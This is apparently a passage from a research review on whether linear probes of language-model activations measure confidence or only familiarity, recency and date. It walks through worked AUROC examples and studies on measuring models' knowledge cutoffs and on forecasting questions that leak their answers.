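Linear probes also distinguished individual first-stage strings from sixth-stage strings, with over 90% accuracy on strings not used to train the probe (guessing gives 50%). Accuracy was about 80% when the strings were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the sentences were more varied. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had been trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, or had not been fine-tuned.

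Krasheninnikov and colleagues then looked at copies of the model saved after each training stage, and included groups that the model had not yet seen. Unseen groups lay at one end of the scale, the latest group at the other, and groups from earlier stages in between. A direction computed only from the difference between seen and unseen groups also ordered the stages. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown entities might therefore be part of a finer scale that also reflects recency.

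To test whether the scale reflects when the model first saw a group or when it last saw it, they trained the model on one of the six groups again, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the "most recent" end. Groups that had originally come after it sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. Fifteen passes over a group moved it further toward the recent end than five did.

But recency does not explain the whole signal. In another experiment, the seventh stage consisted of 30 passes over all six groups shuffled together. The model had then seen every group equally recently, so a pure recency signal should have disappeared. Probe accuracy for the first and sixth groups fell from over 90% to about 63%, but most of the drop came in the first few passes, and the rest of the signal persisted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open exactly what the scale measures.

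The model can also learn to report this information. After further fine-tuning to say which of two stages a string came from, it answered correctly for 79.8% of strings not used in that fine-tuning. The study does not show that models use the information without such training.

These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the whole effect comes from fine-tuning on simple questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found roughly the same direction in four separate runs, which suggests to them that it existed before the fine-tuning. They did not test whether it records the order of the original training data. If it does, or if a developer fine-tunes a forecasting model on news in date order, the training-order signal would follow calendar order, and a probe could use it as another guide to date.

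### Matching prompts on output confidence

A model might be more confident about strings it was trained on recently, so the probes could be detecting confidence rather than training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this on a model fine-tuned in two stages, using 13 statistics for each prompt. Six describe the activation vector: its length, its largest value, and the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of its values. The other seven describe the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. These are the largest logit, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the logits, and the entropy of the resulting probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible.

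The procedure for the six activation statistics was as follows:

1. Compute the statistics for every prompt in the probe's training set.
2. Divide the range of each statistic into N bins, with N between 5 and 75. Together, the six statistics then define N⁶ cells.
3. In each cell, discard prompts at random from the stage that has more of them until both stages have the same number. If a cell holds 30 prompts from the first stage and 12 from the second, 18 first-stage prompts go. A cell with prompts from only one stage drops out.
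4. Train a probe on the prompts that remain.
5. Train a second probe on a random sample of the same size, to show how much accuracy falls just because there is less data, and a third on the full training set.
6. Score all three probes on the same held-out strings.

They repeated this for the seven logit statistics, so they matched each set separately and never all 13 at once.

The probe trained on matched prompts did about as well as the one trained on a random sample at all but two or three of the last ten token positions. At those positions it was less accurate, and the gap was larger for the logit statistics. A further test used 20 generated continuations of each prompt and matched the stages on how uncertain and how varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but most of the signal remained.

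The matching could only be approximate because the probe's training set had about 12,800 prompts, and even five bins per statistic give 15,625 cells for six statistics and 78,125 for seven. Narrow bins leave few prompts to train on, but with wide bins, prompts in the same cell can still differ on the matched statistics.

The logit statistics also measure confidence about the next token, which may be only weakly related to confidence in the answer. A model can assign high probability to "The" as the first word of its answer even when it is uncertain about the rest. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the probes depend mainly on confidence visible in the output, but it is weaker evidence about whether they depend on confidence that the output does not show.

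Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that familiarity and recency might both reflect how models encode "some notion of confidence". Given their matching results, this confidence would have to be mostly hidden from the next-token probabilities, and that is the kind a confidence probe is meant to recover. If the suggestion is right, a probe whose direction resembles the one for seen and unseen entities could be measuring both familiarity and confidence, and the resemblance alone would not be enough to dismiss the probe as a novelty detector.

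There is some evidence that models represent uncertainty separately from unfamiliarity. Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions that a chat version of Gemma did answer. In ordinary text, the latent responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation, such as the cause of a fire, which have nothing to do with unfamiliar names. But models make more mistakes about unfamiliar entities, so familiarity could still account for part of the 0.73.

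## How unfamiliarity can pass for confidence

Activations carry information about dates and about whether the model has seen a subject before. Models also make more mistakes about new or obscure subjects, so a confidence probe can lower its training loss by using either signal. We can see how good such a probe could look by supposing that it uses only these signals.

### A probe that reads only the period

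In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 500 about events before its training cutoff and 500 about events after it. It gets 80% of the pre-cutoff questions right and 40% of the post-cutoff ones. The probe detects which period a question belongs to and outputs the model's success rate for that period.

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
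| Pre-cutoff | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Post-cutoff | 200 | 300 | 0.4 |

The expected calibration error is 0, because exactly 80% of the answers rated 0.8 and 40% of those rated 0.4 are right. The Brier score is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20. Forecasting the overall success rate, 0.6, for every question would score 0.24, so the probe also beats the usual baseline.

To calculate AUROC, we can pair each right answer with each wrong one, which gives 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs. In 120,000 pairs, the right answer is pre-cutoff and the wrong one is post-cutoff, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 20,000 pairs, the periods are reversed and the probe ranks the wrong answer higher. In the remaining 100,000 pairs, both answers come from the same period, so they tie and count as half. The AUROC is (120,000 + 50,000) / 240,000, or 0.71.

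Within either period, all the probe's scores are equal, so its AUROC is 0.5. The probe therefore can't help anyone decide which of the model's post-cutoff forecasts to trust.

The same calculation works for any signal that only sorts questions into two groups. Let *a* be the share of right answers that fall in the familiar group, and *b* the share of wrong answers that do. A randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one with probability a(1 − b), and the two tie with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Counting ties as half gives

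AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

In the example, a = 400/600 = 0.67 and b = 100/400 = 0.25, which again gives 0.71.

The formula can also be written in terms of success rates. If a share *s* of the questions is familiar, the model's success rates on the two groups are p₁ and p₂, and its overall success rate is *m*, then

AUROC = 1/2 + s(1 − s)(p₁ − p₂) / (2m(1 − m))

The model's accuracy on two groups of questions, and the number of questions in each, determine how well a probe could score from group membership alone. With 900 pre-cutoff questions and 100 post-cutoff ones, the same probe would score only 0.60.

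Real probes can also score well overall but rank answers poorly within groups. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from just before a reasoning model's final answer. They tested it on four sets of factual questions, sampling ten answers to each question. For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration error never exceeded 0.08. But the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was 0.65, and in a second model it was 0.64. These figures were 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled AUROC for all answers. They conclude that the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Their groups are single questions, not periods, and even a probe that perfectly read the model's average confidence in each question would do badly on this test. So the result shows that a pooled AUROC can come mostly from differences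 between groups, but not that the probe reads novelty.

### Using only post-cutoff questions

If the pre-cutoff questions are dropped, a probe can't gain anything by detecting that a question is about events after the cutoff, since all the remaining questions are. It could still respond to how novel each question is, because a question about next year's US budget is less novel to a model than one about a company founded last month.

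Another made-up set has 1,000 questions, all post-cutoff. The model gets 55% right on the half about familiar entities and 25% right on the half about unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is 40%, the same as for the post-cutoff questions in the first example. Here a = 275/400 = 0.69 and b = 225/600 = 0.375, so a probe that reads only familiarity has an AUROC of 0.66.

The probe scores even higher if it can distinguish finer degrees of familiarity. Suppose it sorts the 1,000 questions into five equal groups by familiarity, with success rates of 65%, 50%, 40%, 30% and 15%. The overall rate is still 40%, but the AUROC rises to 0.70, almost what the first probe got from the cutoff itself. Brzezinka's results for Polish names suggest that some models distinguish many degrees of familiarity and others few.

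Unfamiliarity could also vary with time since the cutoff. A model's training data may include the candidates for an election held a month after the cutoff, but not for one held two years later. If the model's accuracy is lower for later events, a probe that tracks dates will rank post-cutoff questions better than chance.

### How much the question alone predicts

The examples assume large differences in accuracy between groups. Several experiments measure how well such differences predict right answers in practice. They make the prediction from the question, before the model has answered.

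Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer questions correctly without using the model's activations. They converted each question to a vector with a separate text-embedding model of only 22.7 million parameters, then trained a classifier on the vectors. Across six datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Llama's success rate varies by subject, so a classifier can do well partly by recognising the subject. It can also use the form of the question, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options. A forecasting set that mixes elections with share prices, or yes-or-no questions with open ones, could offer the same shortcuts.

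Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the two kinds of input. They trained a probe on activations from the last token of trivia questions, and another classifier on an OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text. They then tested both on other subjects. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
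| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. A high AUROC on the kind of question used in training is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads anything private to the model. The probe did better than the classifier on new subjects, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as a sign that it reads the model's own assessment of its competence.

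Familiarity would explain much of the same pattern, because activations reflect it for people and cities alike. The extreme cases fit either confidence or familiarity. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring right answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but an answer about A. A. Milne that was ten years off also scored near the top. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored at the low end, where one would expect both low confidence and obscure names.

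*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of names more directly. The researchers reduced each question to its named entities and nouns, put these in the sentence "This text discusses …", and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. The probes still had to predict whether the model answered the original question correctly. On three factual datasets, they kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' advantage over chance. If an original probe had an AUROC of 0.80, keeping 75% would mean about 0.73. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the concepts. Topic could account for part of it, since a list of nouns also shows what a question is about. On one set of school maths problems, where the nouns are little guide to difficulty, the probes trained on the reduced sentences had an AUROC of about 0.49, which is roughly chance.

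Ashuach and colleagues also trained probes to predict one model's success from another model's activations. Over full test sets, a model's own activations were not consistently better at predicting its success than another model's. The models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would mostly predict the other's. When the researchers scored the probes only on questions where the two models differed, each model's own activations did predict its factual answers better. The advantage was small, between about 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC when the other models included a larger one, and there was no advantage on maths. Most of what these probes read about a factual question is therefore common to several models. That could include familiarity, because developers train their models on much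 of the same public text.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning whole models to predict whether an answer would be correct. Given only a question from the MMLU exam benchmark, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so predicting success every time would do about as well. These two figures alone are therefore weak evidence on whether Llama has private access to its own knowledge.

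Letting the model answer first adds more information on maths than on factual questions. On factual questions, Kale found that the best probes beat the model's stated confidence by a similar margin before the answer (0.11 AUROC) and after it (0.10). On maths, the AUROC of stated confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. Working through a maths problem can reveal that it is hard, whereas naming a capital city depends on whether the model has stored the fact.

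Forecasting looks more like factual recall in this respect. Sarfati and colleagues obtained an AUROC of about 0.76 from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. All ten sampled answers to a question share these activations, so the probe can only rank questions against one another. But most of the prompts include news articles, which contain evidence about the outcome. The AUROC could therefore come from a forecast the model has already made, from how familiar the question is, or from a mixture of both.

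### Three ways to train the probe

A researcher can train a probe on pre-cutoff questions and apply it to post-cutoff ones, train it on a mixture of both, or train it on post-cutoff questions alone. The choice affects which scores would reveal familiarity, but none of the options removes it.

We can compare them by extending the made-up numbers. Suppose three quarters of the pre-cutoff questions concern familiar entities, with a success rate of 90%, and the rest concern unfamiliar ones, with a success rate of 50%. That averages to the 80% used before. Post-cutoff questions are split evenly between familiar and unfamiliar entities, with success rates of 55% and 25%. A probe reads only a question's period and familiarity, and outputs that group's success rate in the training data.

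| Training questions | Output for familiar and unfamiliar post-cutoff questions | AUROC on post-cutoff questions | ECE on post-cutoff questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cutoff only | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 0.55 and 0.25 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Post-cutoff only | 0.55 and 0.25 | 0.66 | 0 |

A probe trained only on pre-cutoff questions cannot learn that post-cutoff questions are harder. It can still learn that obscure entities go with wrong answers, and that pattern carries over to post-cutoff questions. Its calibration on those questions is very poor, but its AUROC looks respectable. A researcher who reported only AUROC, or who rescaled the outputs on a few post-cutoff questions, would miss the poor calibration that signals a problem.

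In a real model the transfer could also go wrong in less predictable ways. A direction that hardly varies among pre-cutoff questions may vary a lot afterwards, and training does little to determine the probe's weight on it. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the probe was reading novelty. A model's confidence about past events depends largely on whether it can recall the answer, but its confidence about future events has to depend on something else, and the model may encode the two differently. The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues transferred between factual subjects but not to maths word problems, which shows that a direction for confidence in recall need not work for other tasks.

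Training on a mixture of pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions rewards the probe most for reading the date. If the test set also has equal numbers of questions from each period, the probe in this example has an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 on the post-cutoff questions alone. The extra 0.13 comes from the difference between periods, so it doesn't help someone who will only ask about the future.

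A probe trained only on questions about events after the model's training cutoff can't improve its training score by telling pre-cutoff events from post-cutoff ones. It can still learn to rely on how familiar each question is to the model and how long after the cutoff the event falls. It also has fewer training examples, because only questions that have already resolved can be labeled.

Keeping subjects apart is a separate choice that can remove some shortcuts. Seo and colleagues split the questions in the ParaRel dataset so that no subject appeared in both training and test. The AUROC of the classifier given only the question text fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the original score had therefore come from recognising subjects, but the activations also held a signal that carried over to new subjects. This signal could be confidence,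 but it could also be familiarity, since the features that Ferrando and colleagues found for unknown names worked for players, films, cities and songs.

Published designs don't always fit one of these categories. Sarfati and colleagues trained their probes for the 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions that the model's developers had already used to train the model, then tested the probes on 302 other questions. The training questions may therefore have been more familiar to the model than the test questions, which would make this partly a transfer from familiar to unfamiliar questions, regardless of when the events took place.

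### Correctness labels and event labels

The examples so far use the correctness label. With event labels, novelty helps a probe only if familiar and unfamiliar questions resolve "yes" at different rates. The two-group formula still applies, but it counts events that happened instead of right answers. If both groups resolve "yes" equally often, then a = b and the AUROC is 0.5.

In practice, the share of questions that resolve "yes" can easily differ before and after the cutoff, because it depends on who wrote the questions and how. Paleka and colleagues point out that researchers often generate questions from news reports, which favour events that happened and rarely mention dull things that did not happen. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people wrote 500 pre-cutoff questions, of which 40% resolved "yes", and a program generated 500 post-cutoff questions from the news, of which 60% resolved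 "yes". A probe that detects only whether a question is from before or after the cutoff would have an AUROC of 0.60 for predicting events. It would rate the events in newer questions as more likely, the reverse of what a novelty detector does with correctness labels.

The deadline in a question can also reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and found that at least 3.8% had resolved early. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve "no" only when its deadline arrives, so if it has already resolved, the answer must be "yes". A probe that reads the deadline from the activations could learn this rule and predict some events correctly without estimating how likely they were.

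Unfamiliarity does not always predict mistakes. If a model answers "no" to every yes-or-no question about an unfamiliar subject, and 85% of those questions resolve "no", it is right 85% of the time, perhaps more often than on familiar subjects. Even a probe trained on correctness labels could then learn to give unfamiliar questions higher confidence scores. Anyone judging a probe should therefore compare the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions before assuming that unfamiliarity raises or lowers the score.

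### When unfamiliarity is a good reason for doubt

Familiarity, treated so far as a confound, could instead be a cause of the model's credence, because a sensible forecaster is less sure about unfamiliar things. In the first example, a forecaster who knew only the period of each question should give a probability of 0.8 for the pre-cutoff answers and 0.4 for the rest. If the model forms its credence this way, a probe that outputs 0.8 and 0.4 measures that credence perfectly, and a researcher who corrected for familiarity would remove part of what the probe ought to measure.

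This objection is right about many questions. But the output of a probe that tracked a well-calibrated forecaster would also fall as subjects became more obscure, so that fall alone is not a good reason to reject a probe.

Even if familiarity helps cause a model's forecast, a probe that reads familiarity isn't reading the forecast itself. A doctor's estimate of a patient's heart disease risk depends partly on age. Someone who knew only the patients' ages could predict the doctor's estimates fairly well, but would be wrong about healthy 80-year-olds and sick 40-year-olds. Similarly, a model's credence can depend on base rates and the evidence in the prompt as well as familiarity. A probe that reads only familiarity will misjudge the model's credence where base rates and evidence matter most.

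How familiar a question is doesn't always match how certain a model should be about it. A model should be nearly certain of the answer to the earlier question of whether Tervalin Logistics will be worth more than a trillion dollars, even though the company is unfamiliar. It may also have read a great deal about the Super Bowl and still have no reason to favour heads or tails in the coin toss before the next one.

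Ordinary question sets contain few such cases, so these cases hardly affect the overall score. In the following made-up set of 1,000 questions, familiarity and certainty usually go together. For each question, one probe outputs the model's success rate on familiar questions or on unfamiliar ones, depending on which kind it is. The other outputs the model's credence, which is well calibrated.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | Familiarity probe | Credence probe |
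|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, nearly certain | 400 | 380 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Familiar, coin toss | 100 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar, nearly certain | 100 | 95 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar, coin toss | 400 | 200 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Over the whole set, both probes have an expected calibration error of 0. The familiarity probe has an AUROC of 0.67 and the credence probe has 0.78, a gap that a reader could attribute to an imperfect probe. On the 200 questions where familiarity and certainty diverge, the credence probe's AUROC is still 0.78, but the familiarity probe's is 0.22, which means it usually ranks wrong answers above right ones.

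As with the Tervalin question, the comparison works only if the model's own forecasts differ from what one would expect from familiarity. If they don't, the objection holds for that model. And if the success rate on familiar questions is only 55%, a familiarity probe will output 0.55 for the Super Bowl coin, which is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from a correct reading of the model's credence.

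Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, also used cases where two signals disagree, here to separate whether an answer is right from whether the model judges it to be right. Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand maths problems and questions about film actors, and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For one right and one wrong answer to each question, Lu recorded the model's activations at the end of the answer, then asked the model in a separate turn whether the answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs in which the model judged both answers confidently.

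Lu computed an ordinary correctness direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Lu then compared how it ranked right answers that the model had rejected and wrong answers that it had endorsed. A direction that tracks the truth should rank the rejected right answers higher. Lu fitted the direction on maths and tested it on films, then did the reverse, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The endorsed wrong answers ranked higher in all eight comparisons, so the direction followed the model's judgement even though the training labels marked only whether answers were correct.

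This is some evidence for the credence explanation, since a model's judgement of its own answer is close to a credence. Familiarity with the questions can't easily explain the result, because each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, and anything they shared cancelled out when Lu subtracted the averages. The answers could still differ in familiarity, for example if one named a more famous actor. The activations also come from after the model answered, on questions about maths and existing films, so the result may not apply to a probe used on a forecasting question before the model responds.

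Lu's algebra carries over to familiarity and confidence. Suppose a question's activation vector is

x = f·u + c·v + noise

where *f* is 1 for a familiar question and −1 for an unfamiliar one, *c* is 1 if the model is confident and −1 if it is not, and *u* and *v* are the directions that encode them. Suppose also that the training set contains only questions where the two agree. Subtracting the average activations for unfamiliar, unconfident questions from those for familiar, confident ones gives the probe direction w = 2(u + v). The average score of unfamiliar but confident questions, minus that of familiar but unconfident ones, is then

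w · (2v − 2u) = 4(‖v‖² − ‖u‖²)

The difference is positive if the model encodes confidence more strongly than familiarity, and negative if it encodes familiarity more strongly. So a probe trained on ordinary questions can rank these cases by familiarity even if the activations contain a good confidence signal. Adding such cases to the training set would let a logistic regression learn to tell the two directions apart.

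Forecasting prompts with news articles may already include cases that distinguish credence from familiarity. Sarfati and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on only 26% to 33% when none did. If the subject is obscure but an article names the answer, a probe that reads credence should give a high score, and one that reads only the subject's familiarity should give a low one.

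## Choosing questions and fixing where the model's knowledge ends

The examples so far assumed that a researcher knows which questions concern events after the model's cutoff. In practice, the researcher has to establish this before testing a probe. The developer's stated cutoff may be too early or too late, and the model's answers about its own knowledge are no more reliable. After establishing the cutoff, the researcher has to choose questions whose dates, subjects and wording do not predict the right answers.

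### Stated and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to the words that appear in the text. The month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

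RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. The data also included large web scrapes with many older copies of the same articles. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data came from before 2023, and the deduplication filters had missed copies that differed only slightly.

This method finds the version of a text that best matches the model, whereas a probe test requires the latest date the training data covers. RedPajama's perplexity is lowest on versions from 2019, but the model could still have been trained on text about 2022. The method does work on small models, which are the ones researchers mostly probe. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had their lowest perplexity on text from the same date, and 100 articles per month were enough for consistent results.

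Another approach is to ask the model about dated events and look for drops in its score. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024. The developer's stated cutoff is January 2025, while the model's own answer was April 2024. If a model's knowledge declines in steps like this, a single cutoff date doesn't describe well where it ends.

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model was trained on nothing later. Some cutoff dates cover only the main stage of training and leave out user feedback that the developer collected afterwards.

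### Measuring knowledge with FinDendro

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark for comparing what models know with what they say they know. It has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates. The right answer is the value published at the time, not a later revision.

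Each fact has four prompts. The first is a plain multiple-choice question, such as what US inflation was in June 2023, with the options 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. The second lists every value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, so the model's choice gives both its answer and whether it claims to know it. The third does the same but asks the model to predict the value instead of recalling it. The fourth adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the month before the one in question.

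A model can often get such questions right without remembering anything. Inflation changes slowly, so repeating last month's figure may be enough. Qian and colleagues found that this strategy picked the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and they left those facts out when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score 78% without knowing any of the decisions. For these decisions, Qian and colleagues averaged the accuracy for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, which lowers that model's score to one third. After both controls, 1,340 facts remain and guessing scores about 27%.

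To find where knowledge ends, they set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020:

T = C + ½(B − C)

where C is chance and B is the earlier accuracy. If B is 67%, the threshold is 47%. Knowledge ends in the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, is above T. They located the end of knowledge claims in a similar way, as the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge more than half as often as it does for 2015 to 2020.

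| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims of knowledge end | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff. A researcher who treated its 2022 and 2023 questions as known to the model would mislabel most of them. Questions about events after the stated cutoff would still be labeled correctly, because the model's knowledge ends before that date. The measured end of a model's knowledge depends partly on the threshold. Moving the threshold to one third of the way up from chance changed the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter, but widened GPT-4o's gap between knowledge and claims from one quarter to six.

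FinDendro's questions may be too hard for the models that researchers usually probe. Qwen3-8B got 36% of the controlled facts right and Qwen3.5-9B 37%, so they knew too little for a drop in accuracy to show clearly where their knowledge ends. For models of this size, perplexity or a set of better-known facts is more likely to show it.

### Asking the model what it knows

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but labeled only 38% of the full set as known. It was right on 61% of the facts it labeled as unknown. In one case it labeled Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as unknown, then gave the correct value, $55.51, as a guess.

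Some researchers keep only the facts a model labels as unknown and treat its answers about them as forecasts. Qian and colleagues tried this with GPT-5. The model labeled 46% of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff as unknown, but still answered 75% of these correctly. Its accuracy on facts from after the cutoff was 33%.

Telling a model that the current date is in the past doesn't help either. When GPT-5 was given such a date, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy also barely changed, but it claimed to know the outcome more often.

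Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested such instructions on historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They told the model to act as if its knowledge stopped in a given year, then asked whether the event had ever happened. With a plain instruction, the model gave the required "no" 67% of the time when the stated cutoff was the year of the event, and 75% when it was nine years earlier. Their best prompt, which makes the model restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts before answering, raised this to about 90%. But FinDendro shows that a model can change what it says while still using what it knows, so even that prompt would not make an old question equivalent to one about events after the model's real cutoff. Declaring a date also does not reliably change the year implied by a model's verb tenses.

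### Comparing facts from the same period

A model's knowledge claims could appear informative just because it claims to know more about periods it remembers better. Qian and colleagues therefore grouped the facts into five-year periods before 2021 and half-year periods from 2021 on. In each period, they subtracted the model's accuracy on facts it denied knowing from its accuracy on facts it claimed to know. They then averaged these differences, weighting each period by its number of facts.

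| Model | Accuracy when it claims to know | Accuracy when it denies knowing | Overall difference | Difference within periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

When the facts come from the same period, about half of the apparent value of the claims disappears for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but almost none disappears for Llama-3.3-70B.

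The same calculation works for a confidence probe if high and low outputs replace claims and denials. If a probe reads only the date, its high-scoring and low-scoring answers should be about equally accurate within a short period. If it reads the model's credence, a difference in accuracy should remain, but so would any difference due to familiarity.

FinDendro's periods are too long for a probe test, because a date signal can still help within a five-year block. GPT-5's knowledge cutoff falls in the third quarter of 2024, so the second half of that year mixes events from before and after the cutoff. The test needs shorter periods, and none should cross the cutoff.

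### How much to leave out around the cutoff

A model's knowledge usually fades over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits each model's results with a curve that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and then stays at a low level. Claude Haiku 5.5's curve began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, the model's stated cutoff. By topic, it reached the low level in March for market-wide prices, June for industry news and August for economic policy. A cutoff measured on share prices could therefore be months too early for questions about elections or laws.

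The same study has cases in which the stated cutoff appears too early. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff is 16 February 2026, but its accuracy did not fall to the low level until June. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is 30 April, and its accuracy also fell to that level in June. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the date of the fall stayed in June for Astra but ranged from March to June for Sol, so Sol's stated cutoff may be about right.

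Even an accurate measurement can miss the last months of the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5's average score reached the low level in February 2025, the month its developer gives for reliable knowledge, but the developer says the training data runs to July 2025. The data could have covered any event in those five months without raising the model's average score.

Models trained only on historical text show the same gradual change over a longer timescale. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913, then gave it and two other historical models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They measured surprise in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to a description, divided by the description's length in bytes. Surprise began to rise shortly before each model's cutoff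 and reached a higher level after it. It stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data presumably covers nearly all the events.

These are averages over decades, so they can't show how many months to exclude. People keep writing about events for years, which may be why the last events before a cutoff already surprise a model. If the activations a probe reads carry the same gradual signal, the probe could rank questions by date on both sides of the cutoff.

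A researcher should therefore exclude questions from a range of dates. The range should start when accuracy begins to fall. It should end at the latest month in which accuracy could plausibly have reached its low level, or at the developer's date for the end of the training data, whichever is later. Paleka and colleagues recommend a further buffer of a few months. For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is a firm limit, since the weights cannot contain anything later.

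Questions that fall inside the band can't be used. Qwen3.8-27B's knowledge reached its low level in March 2026, and its developer released it on 14 August. Starting the questions at the release date instead of in March excludes more than five months of them and leaves fewer than four months of resolved ones by early December. An older model allows a longer test period, but more of the people and companies in recent questions will be unfamiliar to it.

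### Questions that reveal their answers

Even questions with safe dates can leak outcomes if researchers select them after the fact. A question with a distant deadline, like the earlier one about civil war in Sudan, can reveal its answer simply by having resolved early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for this reason. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which removes most questions with distant deadlines.

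Questions that a program writes from news reports can be too specific. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on one such dataset, without any news articles. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, although it could not have known about the events. On yes-or-no questions written by users of two forecasting sites, it got 55% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Running a small text classifier like this before training a probe takes little compute, and a high score is a reason to discard the dataset.

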